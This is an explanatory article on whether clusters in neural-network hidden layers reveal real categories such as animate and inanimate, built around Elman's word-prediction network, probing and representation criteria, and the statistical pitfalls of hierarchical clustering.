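# Do clusters in a neural network's hidden layers reveal real categories such as animate and inanimate?

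## Hidden layers, activation patterns and the question about categories

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units, each holding a number, joined by connections of different strengths. Engineers train the network on examples of a task, such as predicting the next word of a sentence, and this training shapes activity inside the network that no engineer designed. When researchers group this activity by similarity, the groups often match categories that people already use. The classic example is a small word-prediction network that the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman described in *Finding Structure in Time* (1990). Its internal activity separated verbs from nouns, and animate nouns from inanimate ones.

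The network may have formed the category of animate things, but reaching that conclusion from the observation takes several steps, and each step needs its own evidence.

### Units, layers and points in a space

Input units receive the data the network processes, and output units hold the result. The units in between are hidden units, and a hidden layer is a row of them. Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry, a unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, and usually squeezes the sum into a fixed range such as 0 to 1. The result is the unit's activation. For example, if a hidden unit receives 1 over a connection of weight 2 and 0.5 over a connection of weight −1, the sum is 1.5, and the logistic function,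 which is commonly used for squeezing, gives an activation of about 0.82.

Training starts from random weights. The trainer presents an example, compares the network's output with the desired output, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. Backpropagation is the usual method for calculating these shifts. The desired outputs apply only to the output units. Nobody specifies what the hidden units should do, so it is interesting when order appears among them.

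An activation vector is the list of activations of all the units in a layer at one moment. If the layer has two units, the list has two numbers, which specify a point on a sheet of paper. With three units, they specify a point in a room. The space of all possible activation vectors is the layer's state space, and it has one dimension per unit. Elman's word network had 150 hidden units, so its state space had 150 dimensions. The distance between two points in that space is calculated the same way as on paper, by squaring the difference on each unit, adding the squares and taking the square root.

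Elman's paper also describes a small network that receives a stream of 1s and 0s, one at a time, and has to predict the next. Every third bit is 0 if the two before it match and 1 if they differ. The network has two hidden units, and a copy of their previous state serves as its memory of earlier bits. After training, one hidden unit was highly active when the incoming bits were identical, and the other when they alternated. If the two activations are plotted as a point, identical bits put it far along one axis and alternating bits put it far along the other. The pairs 00 and 11 have no bit in common, but they land in the same region because the same prediction should follow both. Closeness in a hidden layer can therefore reflect what the task requires, even when the inputs look nothing alike.

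Networks that process words often give each word its own input unit, so that three words become [1 0 0], [0 1 0] and [0 0 1]. Every pair of these vectors is the same distance apart, about 1.41, so the input contains no groups. In the hidden layer, the distances may be very unequal. A cluster is a set of points in that layer that lie closer to one another than to other points. Small clusters can sit inside larger ones, and Elman interpreted the larger regions of the space as higher-level categories.

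A cluster need not correspond to any single unit. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce English text, treated vowels and consonants differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it had two characteristic patterns of activity across all its hidden units, rather than one unit for vowels and another for consonants.

### Three claims about a cluster

People who say that a network "has the category animate" may mean that the clusters exist, that the network's output depends on them, or that they represent the category. A toy example shows how these claims differ. Its hidden layer has two units, A and B, with the following invented activations.

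| Word | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| tiger | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| cup | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| plate | 0.1 | 0.4 |

"Dog" is at a distance of 0.2 from "tiger" and 0.8 from "cup", so anyone who measures the distances will find two clusters, one of animals and one of crockery.

Suppose the network's job is to sort short words from long ones. Its single output unit has a weight of 0 from unit A and a large weight from unit B, which is a little more active for the three-letter words. In an intervention, an experimenter changes the network's internal activity and watches the output. Lowering unit A from 0.9 to 0.1 while the network processes "dog" moves the point from the animal cluster to the other one, but the output does not change, because the network does not use the clusters.

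Suppose we rewire the output to depend on unit A and train the network to predict whether the next word will be "sleeps" or "breaks". The same intervention now flips the prediction for "dog", so the output does depend on the clusters, but this does not settle what the clusters represent. Suppose we also add the word "doll", and the training text is so full of nursery stories that "doll" nearly always comes before "sleeps". Training will tend to put "doll" next to "dog" and "tiger". That placement is an error if the cluster represents living things, but not if it represents words that come before "sleeps". The cluster may also represent nothing and be only a link in the causal chain from input to output, in which case the placement is neither right nor wrong. The distances and the effects of the intervention are the same on all three readings.

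Experienced researchers have also made the error of inferring that a network uses information because its activations contain it. Much research on language models relies on probes, simple classifiers trained to read some property, such as part of speech, off the activation vectors. As Belinkov (2021) observed in *Probing Classifiers*, early work largely assumed that the model uses what a probe finds. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) makes the stronger objection that a successful probe is no evidence either way about whether the model uses the property, and that under some conditions probes score above chance even on meaningless noise.

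Clusters make it especially easy to mistake available information for information the network uses, because they put it in a convenient form. The signal leaving the retina already contains information about which object is in view, but only a very complicated decoder could extract it. Information in well-separated clusters is easy for both a researcher and the next layer to extract. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review that spans philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, distinguishes this usable format from actual use. In the word-length network, for example, unit A is usable but has no effect.

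### Carrying information and representing

The step from use to representation is harder to pin down, partly because "represent" has a weak sense and a strong one. In the weak sense it means carrying information, which has an exact definition. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses mutual information, the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

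I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Two of the four words in the table name animals, so there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a word picked at random names an animal. Knowing the word's cluster removes that uncertainty, so the cluster carries one bit of information about whether the word names an animal. Smoke carries information about fire in the same way. But the measure is symmetrical, so fire also carries information about smoke, and few people would say that a fire represents its smoke.

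Many machine-learning researchers are content with the weak sense, and Baker and colleagues do not treat it as a mistake, since it suits some research well. But it is an easy standard to meet. On this reading, a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement, and matching clusters are enough to show that the network represents animacy.

The weak sense leaves out error. Baker and colleagues give the case of someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaching the eyes. At first the wearer reaches left for things on the right, and it is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet their internal states carry exactly as much information about the scene as anyone else's. Another case is people who see a face in an electric outlet. If some brain state occurs for both faces and outlets, then judged by correlation alone it indicates "face or outlet"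 perfectly. Calling the outlet case a mistake requires some reason to think the state is supposed to indicate faces. The same problem arises with the doll, because its cluster perfectly indicates "animal or doll". *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) makes a similar distinction, using "information" only for what is true but allowing that a representation may be false.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns the strong sense into three criteria. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding also separates the vehicle, the physical state that interacts with the rest of the system, from the content, which is what the vehicle conveys about the input.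 (The philosopher Nicholas Shea has proposed that in a neural network the vehicles are the clusters themselves.)

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) matches each criterion to a kind of experiment. A successful probe is evidence of information, a drop in performance after researchers remove that information is evidence of use, and an improvement after they shift the activity towards the true label is evidence of misrepresentation. The result of this last test depends on the task. Moving the doll's point into the crockery cluster would correct the network about animacy but worsen its next-word predictions, so the doll was already in the right place for the task the network was trained on.

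Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, show what an error would look like in a very small circuit. The circuit receives two shapes and two faces. One internal variable is 1 if the faces have the same expression and 0 if they differ, another does the same for the shapes, and the output depends on whether the two variables match. If both faces are smiling and an experimenter forces the face variable to 0, that value is wrong, and so is the output. This is easy to judge because the circuit's design settles what the variable is for. It is harder to judge a trained network that behaves like the circuit except on one pair of inputs. We could say that the network misrepresents that pair, or that it perfectly implements a slightly different circuit whose design includes the exception. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation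 seems to depend on having grounds to prefer the first description, which is tidier, over the second, which is more accurate.

Yetman defines representation without mentioning error, giving four conditions that are jointly sufficient: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in producing the behaviour. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink at the factory that printed it, but only the information about the streets helps its owner get around, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. These conditions rule out many correlations that have no bearing on behaviour. They are less helpful when two features both bear on the same behaviour, as being alive and coming before "sleeps" do in the toy network.

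### Why animacy is a hard case

English marks most plural nouns with an ending, as in "dogs", but nothing in the form of "dog" or "rock" shows which of them is animate. Other languages build this distinction into their grammar. Zaenen, Carletta and colleagues (2004) point out in *Animacy Encoding in English* that the Navajo sentences for "the girl burnt the potato" and "the potato burnt the girl" have the same nouns in the same order, but the verb takes a different prefix when an inanimate thing acts on an animate one.

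English shows a noun's animacy mostly through the words around it. Verbs limit the subjects and objects they accept, and linguists call these limits selectional restrictions. "Mary stole the money" is fine and "The wind stole the money" is not. Minkoff argues in *Argument Structure and Animacy Entailment* that this is because the role "steal" gives its subject requires something animate. Without the verb, being a subject is a poor clue to animacy. Clark and Begun (1971), in *The semantics of sentence subjects*, note that subjects tend to be actor-like, but the lunch in "The lunch pleased the aardvark very much" does not do anything. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, use pairs of unfinished sentences in which the expected next word depends almost entirely on the verb. "The bridge was inspected by the" leads one to expect a word like "engineer",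 and "The bridge was flooded by the" a word like "storm". Beyond such restrictions, animacy only influences whether speakers choose "the girl's" or "of the girl", and active or passive, and either choice is grammatical.

The boundary of the category is also unclear. Punzo and colleagues define animacy as being alive, sentient, or capable of intentional action, whereas Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, in *When Language Models Fall in Love*, define it as being alive and sentient, so an oak tree is animate only under the first definition. The nouns that Punzo and colleagues use as animate, though, are all words for people, such as "officer" and "farmer". Zaenen and colleagues hold that the distinction that matters in language has more to do with how human-like speakers consider a thing to be, and is not the biological one. Their scheme for labelling English conversations put ghosts and elves with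 humans, and placed organisations, vehicles and intelligent machines alongside animals as "other animates". Three people who applied it independently agreed very well overall, with a chance-corrected score of 0.92 out of 1, mainly because most of the material was humans and abstract things, which are easy to tell apart. Their labels for the categories in between were not reliable.

Children can see that dogs move about by themselves and rocks do not, but a network trained only on text has only word use as evidence of animacy. A cluster of nouns that go with "walk" and "think" will therefore line up with the animate nouns whether it represents animacy or only records which words occur together. Hanna and colleagues raise this worry about their own simplest test, because a model might link the word "shoe" with verbs that take inanimate objects without representing whether a particular shoe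 is alive. They therefore distinguish the animacy of a type, such as peanuts in general, from that of a token, such as one peanut in one story. The two nearly always agree, but a peanut that falls in love in a story is an animate token of an inanimate type.

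## Elman's word-prediction network and the groups found in it

Elman trained his network on artificial sentences, not real English. A computer program generated them from a vocabulary of 29 words, following patterns that he published, so readers can look up which words could appear next to each other. This makes the experiment useful for investigating where an "animate" group comes from.

### The artificial language

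Elman sorted 11 verbs and 18 nouns into classes, such as human nouns, food nouns and verbs of perception. He then wrote sentence templates, each a sequence of two or three classes. A program generated 10,000 sentences by choosing templates at random and filling each slot with a random word from the right class. The sentences had no articles or word endings, as in "woman smash plate", "cat move" and "girl eat bread". The table arranges the templates by the class of the first word.

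| First word | What can follow |
|---|---|
| Human (man, woman) | "eat" + food; perception verb + other inanimate; destruction verb + breakable; intransitive verb; transitive verb + human; "move"-type verb + other inanimate; "move"-type verb alone |
| Animal (cat, mouse) | "eat" + food; transitive verb + animal; "move"-type verb + other inanimate; "move"-type verb alone |
| Aggressor (dragon, monster) | destruction verb + breakable; "eat" + human; "eat" + animal; "eat" + food |
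| Other inanimate (book, rock) | "move"-type verb alone |
| Breakable (plate, glass), food (cookie, sandwich) | These nouns never come first |

A "move"-type verb works with or without an object, so "man move rock" and "rock move" are both possible.

Elman's account contains small inconsistencies, none of which affects the results. He mentions 13 classes and 15 templates in the text, but his tables list 12 and 16. He also gives the total number of words as 27,354, 27,454 and 27,534 in different places. If the program used every template equally often, the 16 printed templates would produce about 27,500 words, and 15 templates, with one of the three-word ones missing, would produce about 27,330. So 27,534 fits the tables and 27,354 fits the text. Elman may have had two versions of the grammar, or someone may have swapped two digits. The journal version also lists "break" as a food, where the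 manuscript has "sandwich". *A Faster Structured-Tag Word-Classification Method*, a later paper on sorting words into classes, reprints the "break" entry with "(!?)" beside it.

Elman coded each word as a list of 31 numbers, with a 1 in that word's own position and 0s everywhere else, so the codes did not make "cat" any more similar to "dog" than to "smash". (He kept two positions spare for later work.) The sentences also ran together without gaps or full stops, as in "woman smash plate cat move man break car".

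### Learning to predict the next word

Elman's design, the simple recurrent network, is the one he used to predict 1s and 0s, on a larger scale. It has 31 input units, 150 hidden units and 31 output units, and another 150 units, the context units, hold the copy of the previous hidden state. Elman (1995), in *Language as a dynamical system*, describes the calculation in words, and in symbols it comes to this:

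h(t) = f(W x(t) + U h(t − 1) + b)

Here x(t) is the code of the current word, h(t − 1) is the previous hidden vector, W holds the weights from the input units, U holds the weights from the context units, b holds a constant for each hidden unit, and f is the squashing function. Only one number in x(t) is 1 and the rest are 0, so W x(t) is the list of 150 weights that lead out of the current word's input unit. Each hidden vector therefore combines contributions from the current word and from what came before it.

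Suppose the sentence is "woman smash plate". The network receives "woman" and produces 31 output activations, one for each input position. Backpropagation compares them with the code for "smash", the next word, and adjusts the weights. The context units then copy the hidden vector, the network receives "smash", and the cycle repeats with "plate" as the correct answer. Elman ran the whole sequence through the network six times.

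Success was hard to measure because even a perfect learner could not know whether "plate" or "glass" would follow "woman smash". Elman's error measure started at about 15.5, the total when each of the 31 outputs is off by a half. A network can reduce it to 1.0 just by switching every output off, since it is then wrong only about the word that appeared. After training the error was 0.88, which looks like almost no improvement on 1.0.

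Elman therefore scored the outputs against the probabilities of the possible next words. For each point in a sentence, he collected all the sentences that were identical up to that point and counted how often each word came next. Crocker's lecture slides, *Simple Recurrent Networks*, illustrate this with three sentences that begin "woman smash". If two continue with "plate" and one with "glass", the target is two thirds for "plate", one third for "glass" and 0 for every other word. The network's error on this measure was 0.053. Elman used these probabilities only for scoring. During training, the target was just the word that actually came next, so the network had to learn the probabilities from repeated examples.

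A second score deals with the fact that probabilities add up to 1 and the network's outputs need not. An output vector can have the right proportions and the wrong overall size. The cosine of the angle between two vectors ignores size:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

For instance, outputs of 0.4 for "plate" and 0.2 for "glass" would get the maximum score of 1, because the ratio is right. The mean cosine was 0.916, with a standard deviation of 0.123.

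Both figures come from the training sentences. The templates and vocabulary allow only a few hundred different sentences, so most of them must have occurred many times in a corpus of 10,000. A network that had memorised which words follow which, without forming any classes, might also score well. Elman raised the possibility of memorisation himself, and examined the hidden layer because of it. He argued that if the network had learned generalisations about classes of words, they should appear there.

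### The tree

Elman froze the weights and ran the corpus through the network once more. This time he ignored the outputs and saved the hidden vector for every word. "Boy" produced a different vector each time, because the preceding words differed, so he averaged all the vectors for each word and ended up with 29 points in a 150-dimensional space. Hierarchical clustering then joined the nearest points, and the nearest groups of points, until they formed one tree. (Tony Plate warned Elman that the averaging could produce such groups by itself, even without learning.)

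The tree in Elman's manuscript contains all 29 words.

| Branch | Group | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs | Three groups: object always, sometimes or never present | break, chase, eat, exist, like, move, see, sleep, smash, smell, think |
| Animate nouns | Humans | man, woman, boy, girl |
| | Large animals | lion, monster, dragon |
| | Small animals | cat, dog, mouse |
| Inanimate nouns | Breakable | plate, glass |
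| | Edible | bread, cookie, sandwich |
| | Others | car, book, rock |

The highest fork in the tree separates verbs from nouns, and the next one on the noun side separates animate from inanimate. But the tree has only one place for each word, and some words in this language had two roles. For example, "break" was placed beside "smash" as a destruction verb, which always has an object, but it is also a "move"-type verb, which may lack one.

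Elman named the groups, and some of his names refer to properties, such as size, that the network received no information about. "Lion", "monster" and "dragon" form a group because the templates have them smash plates and eat people, unlike "cat" and "mouse". "Large animals" is a reasonable name for the group, but "words that come before 'smash' and never come last" would describe the evidence more closely. Elman also explains the group by the verbs that follow these nouns, but he includes "chase", which the printed templates never put after an aggressor noun such as "dragon".

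### Single occurrences of a word

Averages can hide differences among individual vectors, so Elman also clustered the more than 27,000 individual vectors. The resulting tree was too large to print, but he reported that its upper part would be identical to the first tree. Each word's branch continued into smaller branches for its separate occurrences, and no occurrence fell into another word's branch.

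Within the branch for "boy", occurrences at the start of a sentence mostly grouped together, as did those at the end, and the branch for "girl" had the same arrangement. Occurrences at the end were grouped further by the words before them, but those at the start were not, because the preceding words came from an unrelated sentence and were effectively noise. Elman concluded that the hidden layer distinguished both the word and its particular use, and that two uses of "boy" differed in a similar way to two uses of "girl".

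Some of the distances in the hidden layer reflect which word came in, not just what comes next, and the prediction task does not need all of these distances. After "boy" at the start of a sentence, the next word is a verb. After "boy" at the end, it is the first word of a new sentence, as it would be after "plate". Yet all the occurrences of "boy" stayed together. The occurrences of "boy" and "girl" also never mixed, although the templates treat the two words as interchangeable and a network could predict just as well without telling them apart. Each word has its own set of input weights, and training on this task gives no particular reason to make two such sets identical.

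### The invented word "zog"

Elman next tested a word that the network had never received. He gave "zog" its own input code, generated another 10,000 sentences with "zog" wherever "man" could occur, and ran them through the frozen network. In the new tree, "zog" was among the human nouns and had the same relation to the other words as "man" had before. Elman suggested that people learning a language might use word order in a similar way to guess the meaning of an unfamiliar word.

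The equation above shows how this can happen without any learning. Backpropagation changes the weights from an input unit only when that unit is active, and the unit for "zog" had never been active. Elman later wrote, in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, that the weights from an unused input tend towards 0 and that the network no longer "sees" it. On that account, nearly everything in the vector for "zog" came from the context units. The vector that landed among the human nouns was an average of the network's states at the points where "man" would have appeared. If the program used the templates equally often, there were about 1,400 such points. The test is good evidence that preceding words alone can put a vector in the human region, but weaker evidence that the network could classify a new word after one or two exposures.

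In a test reported in the same later paper, Elman trained a new network on 1,000 sentences in which "boy" was sometimes a subject but never an object. Early in training, the network predicted "boy" after "girl talks to" much less strongly than other human nouns. After 10,000 training trials it also predicted "boy" there, although the word had never occurred in that position. With much more training the prediction faded, since the word still never appeared there in the text.

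Elman's explanation is that "boy" shares many contexts with the other human nouns, so its hidden vector lies close to theirs and it inherits their behaviour. The generalisation is real, but the explanation is incomplete. The hidden vector for "boy" is produced when the network receives the word as input, while predicting "boy" depends on a separate set of weights, those leading to its output unit. The same patterns in the text could shape both the input and output weights so that the network handles "boy" as a human noun. In that case, the cluster would accompany the generalisation without causing it.

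### How the templates separate animate from inanimate

The six noun groups in the tree match the six noun classes in the generator one to one. *A Faster Structured-Tag Word-Classification Method* describes the grammar's nouns as animate (human, aggressor and other) and inanimate (breakable, food and other), and the same description fits the tree. Elman wrote the smaller classes directly into the program. No class contained exactly the animate nouns, so that larger group must come from how the templates overlap.

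Nouns for humans, animals and aggressors can all come before "eat", and no inanimate noun can. Someone who knew only which nouns ever precede "eat" could therefore divide all 18 correctly into animate and inanimate.

Position in the sentence gives almost as good a clue. Of the 16 templates, 15 begin with an animate noun. A verb follows 15 of the 19 slots for animate nouns (79%), but only one of the nine slots for inanimate nouns (11%). A new sentence begins after the other eight inanimate slots. Treating the two kinds of noun differently should therefore help a network considerably in predicting the next word. Subjects also tend to be animate in ordinary English, but the clue is less reliable because sentences like "The storm flooded the bridge" are normal.

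Animacy was thus in the training data as a pattern of permitted combinations, and Elman had chosen those combinations to agree with what living and non-living things do. This does not make the result trivial. The network received a stream of arbitrary codes and still ended up with a hidden layer that reflected the pattern at several levels, which not every method achieves. *A Faster Structured-Tag Word-Classification Method* reports that McMahon ran a clustering algorithm on 10,000 sentences from the same grammar and got imperfect groups. In one run, human nouns mixed with the non-aggressive animals, and "sandwich" was separate from "bread" and "cookie". (The paper calls Elman's own results poor, a harsh verdict on a tree in which every noun appears to sit with its own class.)

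The network received each word only as a position in a list of 31, and the English words are labels for the reader. This limits what we can learn from the tree about animacy as such. Suppose Elman had swapped the names "man" and "plate" throughout, so that the sentences read "plate eat bread" and "woman smash man", but had kept every code the same. The training, the weights and the shape of the tree would not change. But one branch would now contain "plate", "woman", "boy" and "girl", so we would not label it "humans".

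*Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences* describes a simple recurrent network with 512 hidden units, trained on real speech addressed to children instead of sentences from a generator. Nobody designed this speech so that its nouns would fall into neat classes. The paper clusters single occurrences of words, including all 175 occurrences of "helicopter".

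### Elman's own reservations

Elman described the hierarchy as "soft". Some categories lie very far apart in the state space, but others share properties and have less distinct boundaries, so a word may be a marginal member of a category. In his 1995 account, for example, nouns are very far from verbs, while "sandwich", "cookie" and "bread" are not very far from "car", "book" and "rock".

Elman also made clear that the network had no access to the content of its categories, because it had no information connecting the structure of the sentences to anything in the world. Jay McClelland, a fellow researcher, compared the task to learning a language by listening to the radio, and Elman called the comparison humorous but entirely accurate. He thought a more realistic model would also receive information about its surroundings, so that it could learn what words mean by associating that information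 with the sentences.

This is consistent with the 1990 paper's other statement that the hidden vectors reflected aspects of the words' meaning, because Elman treated the contexts in which a word occurs as an important part of its meaning. The network had information about those contexts but none about living things, so on his terms it could capture part of what "dog" means. By 1995 he also doubted that a hidden vector represented a word at all, and found it more accurate to treat the vector as the result of processing the word in its context.

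### Embedded clauses and principal components

Sentences of two or three words leave out most of grammar. In "The boy broke the window", "The rock broke the window" and "The window broke", the subject is always a noun, but its role changes. The boy acts, the rock is the instrument, and the window is affected. A tree built from one average per word cannot show these differences, because they depend on the sentence. *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) used these examples to introduce a harder version of the task.

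The new grammar had about two dozen items, including "who" and a full stop. Verbs had to agree with their subjects in number, and relative clauses could separate the two, as in "boys who Mary chases feed cats". A network with 70 hidden units failed when it received the full range of sentences from the start. Elman then trained it in four phases of 10,000 sentences each, going through each set five times and raising the share of complex sentences from none to 25%, 50% and 75%. This worked, and on a newly generated set of sentences the mean cosine between the network's predictions and the correct probabilities was 0.852. After "boys who Mary chases", for example, it predicted a verb that agreed with "boys", despite the singular noun and verb in between.

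A cluster tree shows which hidden states are similar, but not how the network moves from one state to the next as a sentence goes on. The states also have 70 dimensions, too many to view directly, and single units may not correspond to anything of interest. Elman therefore used principal component analysis, which derives a new set of axes for the same space from how the activations of every pair of hidden units vary together. The first axis runs in the direction in which the states vary most, the second in the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. Elman could then plot a sentence as a path along one or two axes at a time. According to *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey of the field, both this kind of projection and the clustering of words by hidden state are still relevant.

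Several axes matched grammatical distinctions:

- The second component separated singular from plural subjects. For "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", the two paths stayed apart throughout the relative clause and came together at the main verb, after which the number of the subject no longer matters for prediction.
- The first and third components separated subjects from objects, and also separated verbs that require an object from those that allow one or exclude one.
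- The fourth separated nouns from verbs.
- On the first and eleventh, a relative clause followed roughly the same path as a main clause, but in a shifted position. Each further level of embedding shifted the path again, and the pattern became unreliable after about three levels.

Elman chose these axes by looking for paths that made sense. With 70 to choose from, some matches could be accidental, and the eleventh component accounts for less of the variation than any of the ten before it. The evidence about number is more convincing because the difference lasts as long as it is needed for the task and then disappears. But Elman did not alter the activity along any of these axes to see whether the predictions changed. He also found a distinction that was not necessary for the task. In "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", the network could have treated the second relative clause as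 a repeat of the first, but the two followed different paths.

The loss of precision with depth most affected sentences with a clause in the middle, because the network has to retain whether the subject is singular or plural until it reaches the main verb. Later recurrent networks have more control over what they retain. *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding* (2019) places one of these, the LSTM, after Elman's work in the history of language models. The LSTM adds learned connections that regulate what enters and leaves the internal state.

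The 1991 network could not have formed an animate group like the earlier one because it had no inanimate nouns. Its nouns were "boy", "girl", "cat" and "dog", their plurals, and the names "John" and "Mary". Elman described the language as purely syntactic and wrote that the work did not address meaning.

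## How a space of activation patterns is divided into groups

The hierarchical clustering that produced Elman's tree uses only the distances between points, not labels such as "noun" or "animate". But the researcher has to choose how to measure distance, how to compare groups, and which vectors to include, and each choice can change the groups.

### Building a tree

Kimes, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering*, describe the usual version, which works from the bottom up. Every point starts as its own group. The procedure then repeatedly joins the two closest groups until only one remains. With N points this takes N − 1 joins, so Elman's 29 words needed 28.

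Two points are commonly compared by the straight-line distance between them. Other measures include the sum of the absolute differences on each unit and the cosine, which Elman used to score his network's predictions. Comparing two groups requires another rule, called the linkage. Single linkage uses the distance between their closest members, complete linkage the distance between their furthest members, and average linkage the mean distance over all pairs with one member from each group. Ward's linkage merges the two groups that would least increase the spread within groups.

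Here is an example with five words, two hidden units and invented activations.

| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| man | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| cat | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| book | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| rock | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| eat | 0.1 | 0.5 |

"Man" and "cat" differ by 0.1 on each unit, so their distance is √(0.01 + 0.01), or about 0.14. "Book" and "rock" are the same distance apart. Every other pair is at least 0.5 apart, so these two pairs become the first groups.

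That leaves three groups. Under average linkage, the distance between the two noun pairs is the mean of four distances (0.61, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.61), which is about 0.61. "Eat" is on average 0.74 from "book" and "rock", and 0.79 from "man" and "cat". The noun pairs are closest, so they join next, and "eat" joins last, at about 0.77. The top fork separates the verb from the nouns, and the next one separates the animate nouns from the inanimate ones, as in Elman's tree.

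In a drawing of the tree, the height of a fork is the distance at which its two branches joined. Cutting the tree at a height of 0.7 gives two groups, the nouns and "eat", and cutting it at 0.5 gives three. The order of the words along the bottom means much less, because we can swap the two branches at any fork without changing the tree. Two words printed side by side may therefore be far apart in the state space.

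### Changing the scale of an axis

Now multiply every activation of unit 2 by three and run the procedure again.

| Join | Original scale | Unit 2 multiplied by three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | "man" with "cat", "book" with "rock" (0.14 each) | The same pairs (0.32 each) |
| 3 | The two noun pairs (0.61) | "eat" with "man" and "cat" (1.06) |
| 4 | "eat" with the four nouns (0.77) | "book" and "rock" with the other three (1.62) |

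The verb "eat" is now grouped with the animate nouns, and no cut through the tree puts all four nouns in a group without it. The order of the words on each unit has not changed, so the split between nouns and verbs depended on the scale of the axes.

The linkage rule can matter as much. If we multiply unit 2 by 1.5 instead, single linkage joins the four nouns first, complete linkage puts "eat" with "book" and "rock", and average linkage puts it with "man" and "cat". The average-linkage result depends on two distances that differ by less than 0.001, so a tiny change in one activation could reverse it. The procedure never undoes a join, so an early near-tie can affect all the joins that follow. Wu, Bien and Panigrahi (2025), in *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence*, say this is why small disturbances in the data often produce different trees.

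The network's behaviour only partly determines the right scale. If we triple a hidden unit's activation and divide its outgoing weights by three, the next layer receives the same sums, but distances in the hidden layer change. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that this freedom makes cosine similarities arbitrary in some simple linear models, because many different sets of similarities go with the same predictions. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem lies in the training and disappears if the model has to keep every vector at length 1. Elman's network had no such constraint, though its squashing function did keep every unit between 0 and 1. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) recommends relying on properties that rescaling does not change, such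 as whether a flat boundary can separate two sets of points. In the example, a straight line can separate "eat" from the nouns at any scale.

Uneven scales are a practical problem in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) examined four early transformers, including BERT and GPT-2, and found that one to five of the 768 dimensions dominated the usual similarity measures in the later layers. In the last layer of XLNet, one dimension had an average activation of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08. When they removed a single dimension from the second-to-last layer of BERT, the new similarities explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones.

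These "rogue" dimensions mostly tracked a word's position in the text and punctuation. When Timkey and van Schijndel set each dimension to zero in turn, the dimensions that dominated the similarities were not those that most affected the model's predictions. A tree built from the raw distances would therefore have reflected little of what the model was doing. They standardised each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which brought the similarities closer to human judgements. Standardising the five-word example restores the original tree, whatever the initial scale of unit 2. But it also gives every unit equal weight, including units that the next layer hardly uses.

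### Trees without groups

Hierarchical clustering produces a tree from any set of points, even random ones. If we label 29 random points with words, the tree still has a top fork and smaller branches, and a reader looking for a theme in a branch may well find one. *Nested partitions from hierarchical clustering statistical validation* (2019) warns that obtaining a tree does not mean the data contain nested groups.

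Kimes and colleagues propose testing a fork by comparing it with forks in data that have no groups. Their test fits a single bell-shaped cloud to all the points below the fork, draws 1,000 artificial data sets from that cloud, and builds a tree from each by the same method. In their example, one fork joined groups of 43 and 53 points, and only 2% of the artificial trees had a distance that large at the top fork. Testing every fork would produce false alarms, so the procedure starts at the top, uses stricter thresholds for smaller branches, and stops descending a branch once a fork fails. In their simulations, they did not test forks with fewer than ten points below them. Under that rule, one could test the fork between animate and inanimate in Elman's tree, because it has 18 nouns below it, but the fork between breakable things and food has too few.

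An ordinary statistical test for a difference between the two groups' averages is simpler but invalid here, because the clustering chose the groups for being far apart. If it cuts a single cloud of points down the middle, the left half will differ from the right half. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, found that such tests give far too many false positives, even when one data set defines the groups and a separate one tests them. This happens because the new points still have to be sorted into left and right before they are compared. Wu and colleagues call testing groups in this way "double dipping". Their method picks each join at random, with known probabilities that favour the closest groups, and uses those probabilities to calculate a valid test for each join.

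Researchers can also check whether a branch is stable. *Scaling Self-Supervised Speech Models Uncovers Deep Linguistic Relationships* (2026) clusters 49 languages by a speech network's internal activity, then resamples the recordings and rebuilds the tree 1,000 times to see which branches reappear. Stability rules out accidents of sampling, but it doesn't show that the groups are separate, because a long, thin cloud of points with no gap in it may split across the middle every time.

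Elman's procedure had to place every word, including words that might not have fitted well in any group, but other methods can leave points out. Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, clustered the activity of nine language models with a method that looks for dense regions and treats everything else as noise. It placed a median of about 45% of word pieces in groups. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) still uses average linkage, but its rule for cutting the tree can leave some items unassigned.

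### Clustering by different vectors

Before clustering, researchers must choose which vector represents a word. When a recurrent network reads "cat", they can use the hidden state just before the word, the state just after it, or the difference between the two. Elman averaged the states after each occurrence of a word. Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a network with 150 hidden units on sequences from Elman's grammar and tried all three options.

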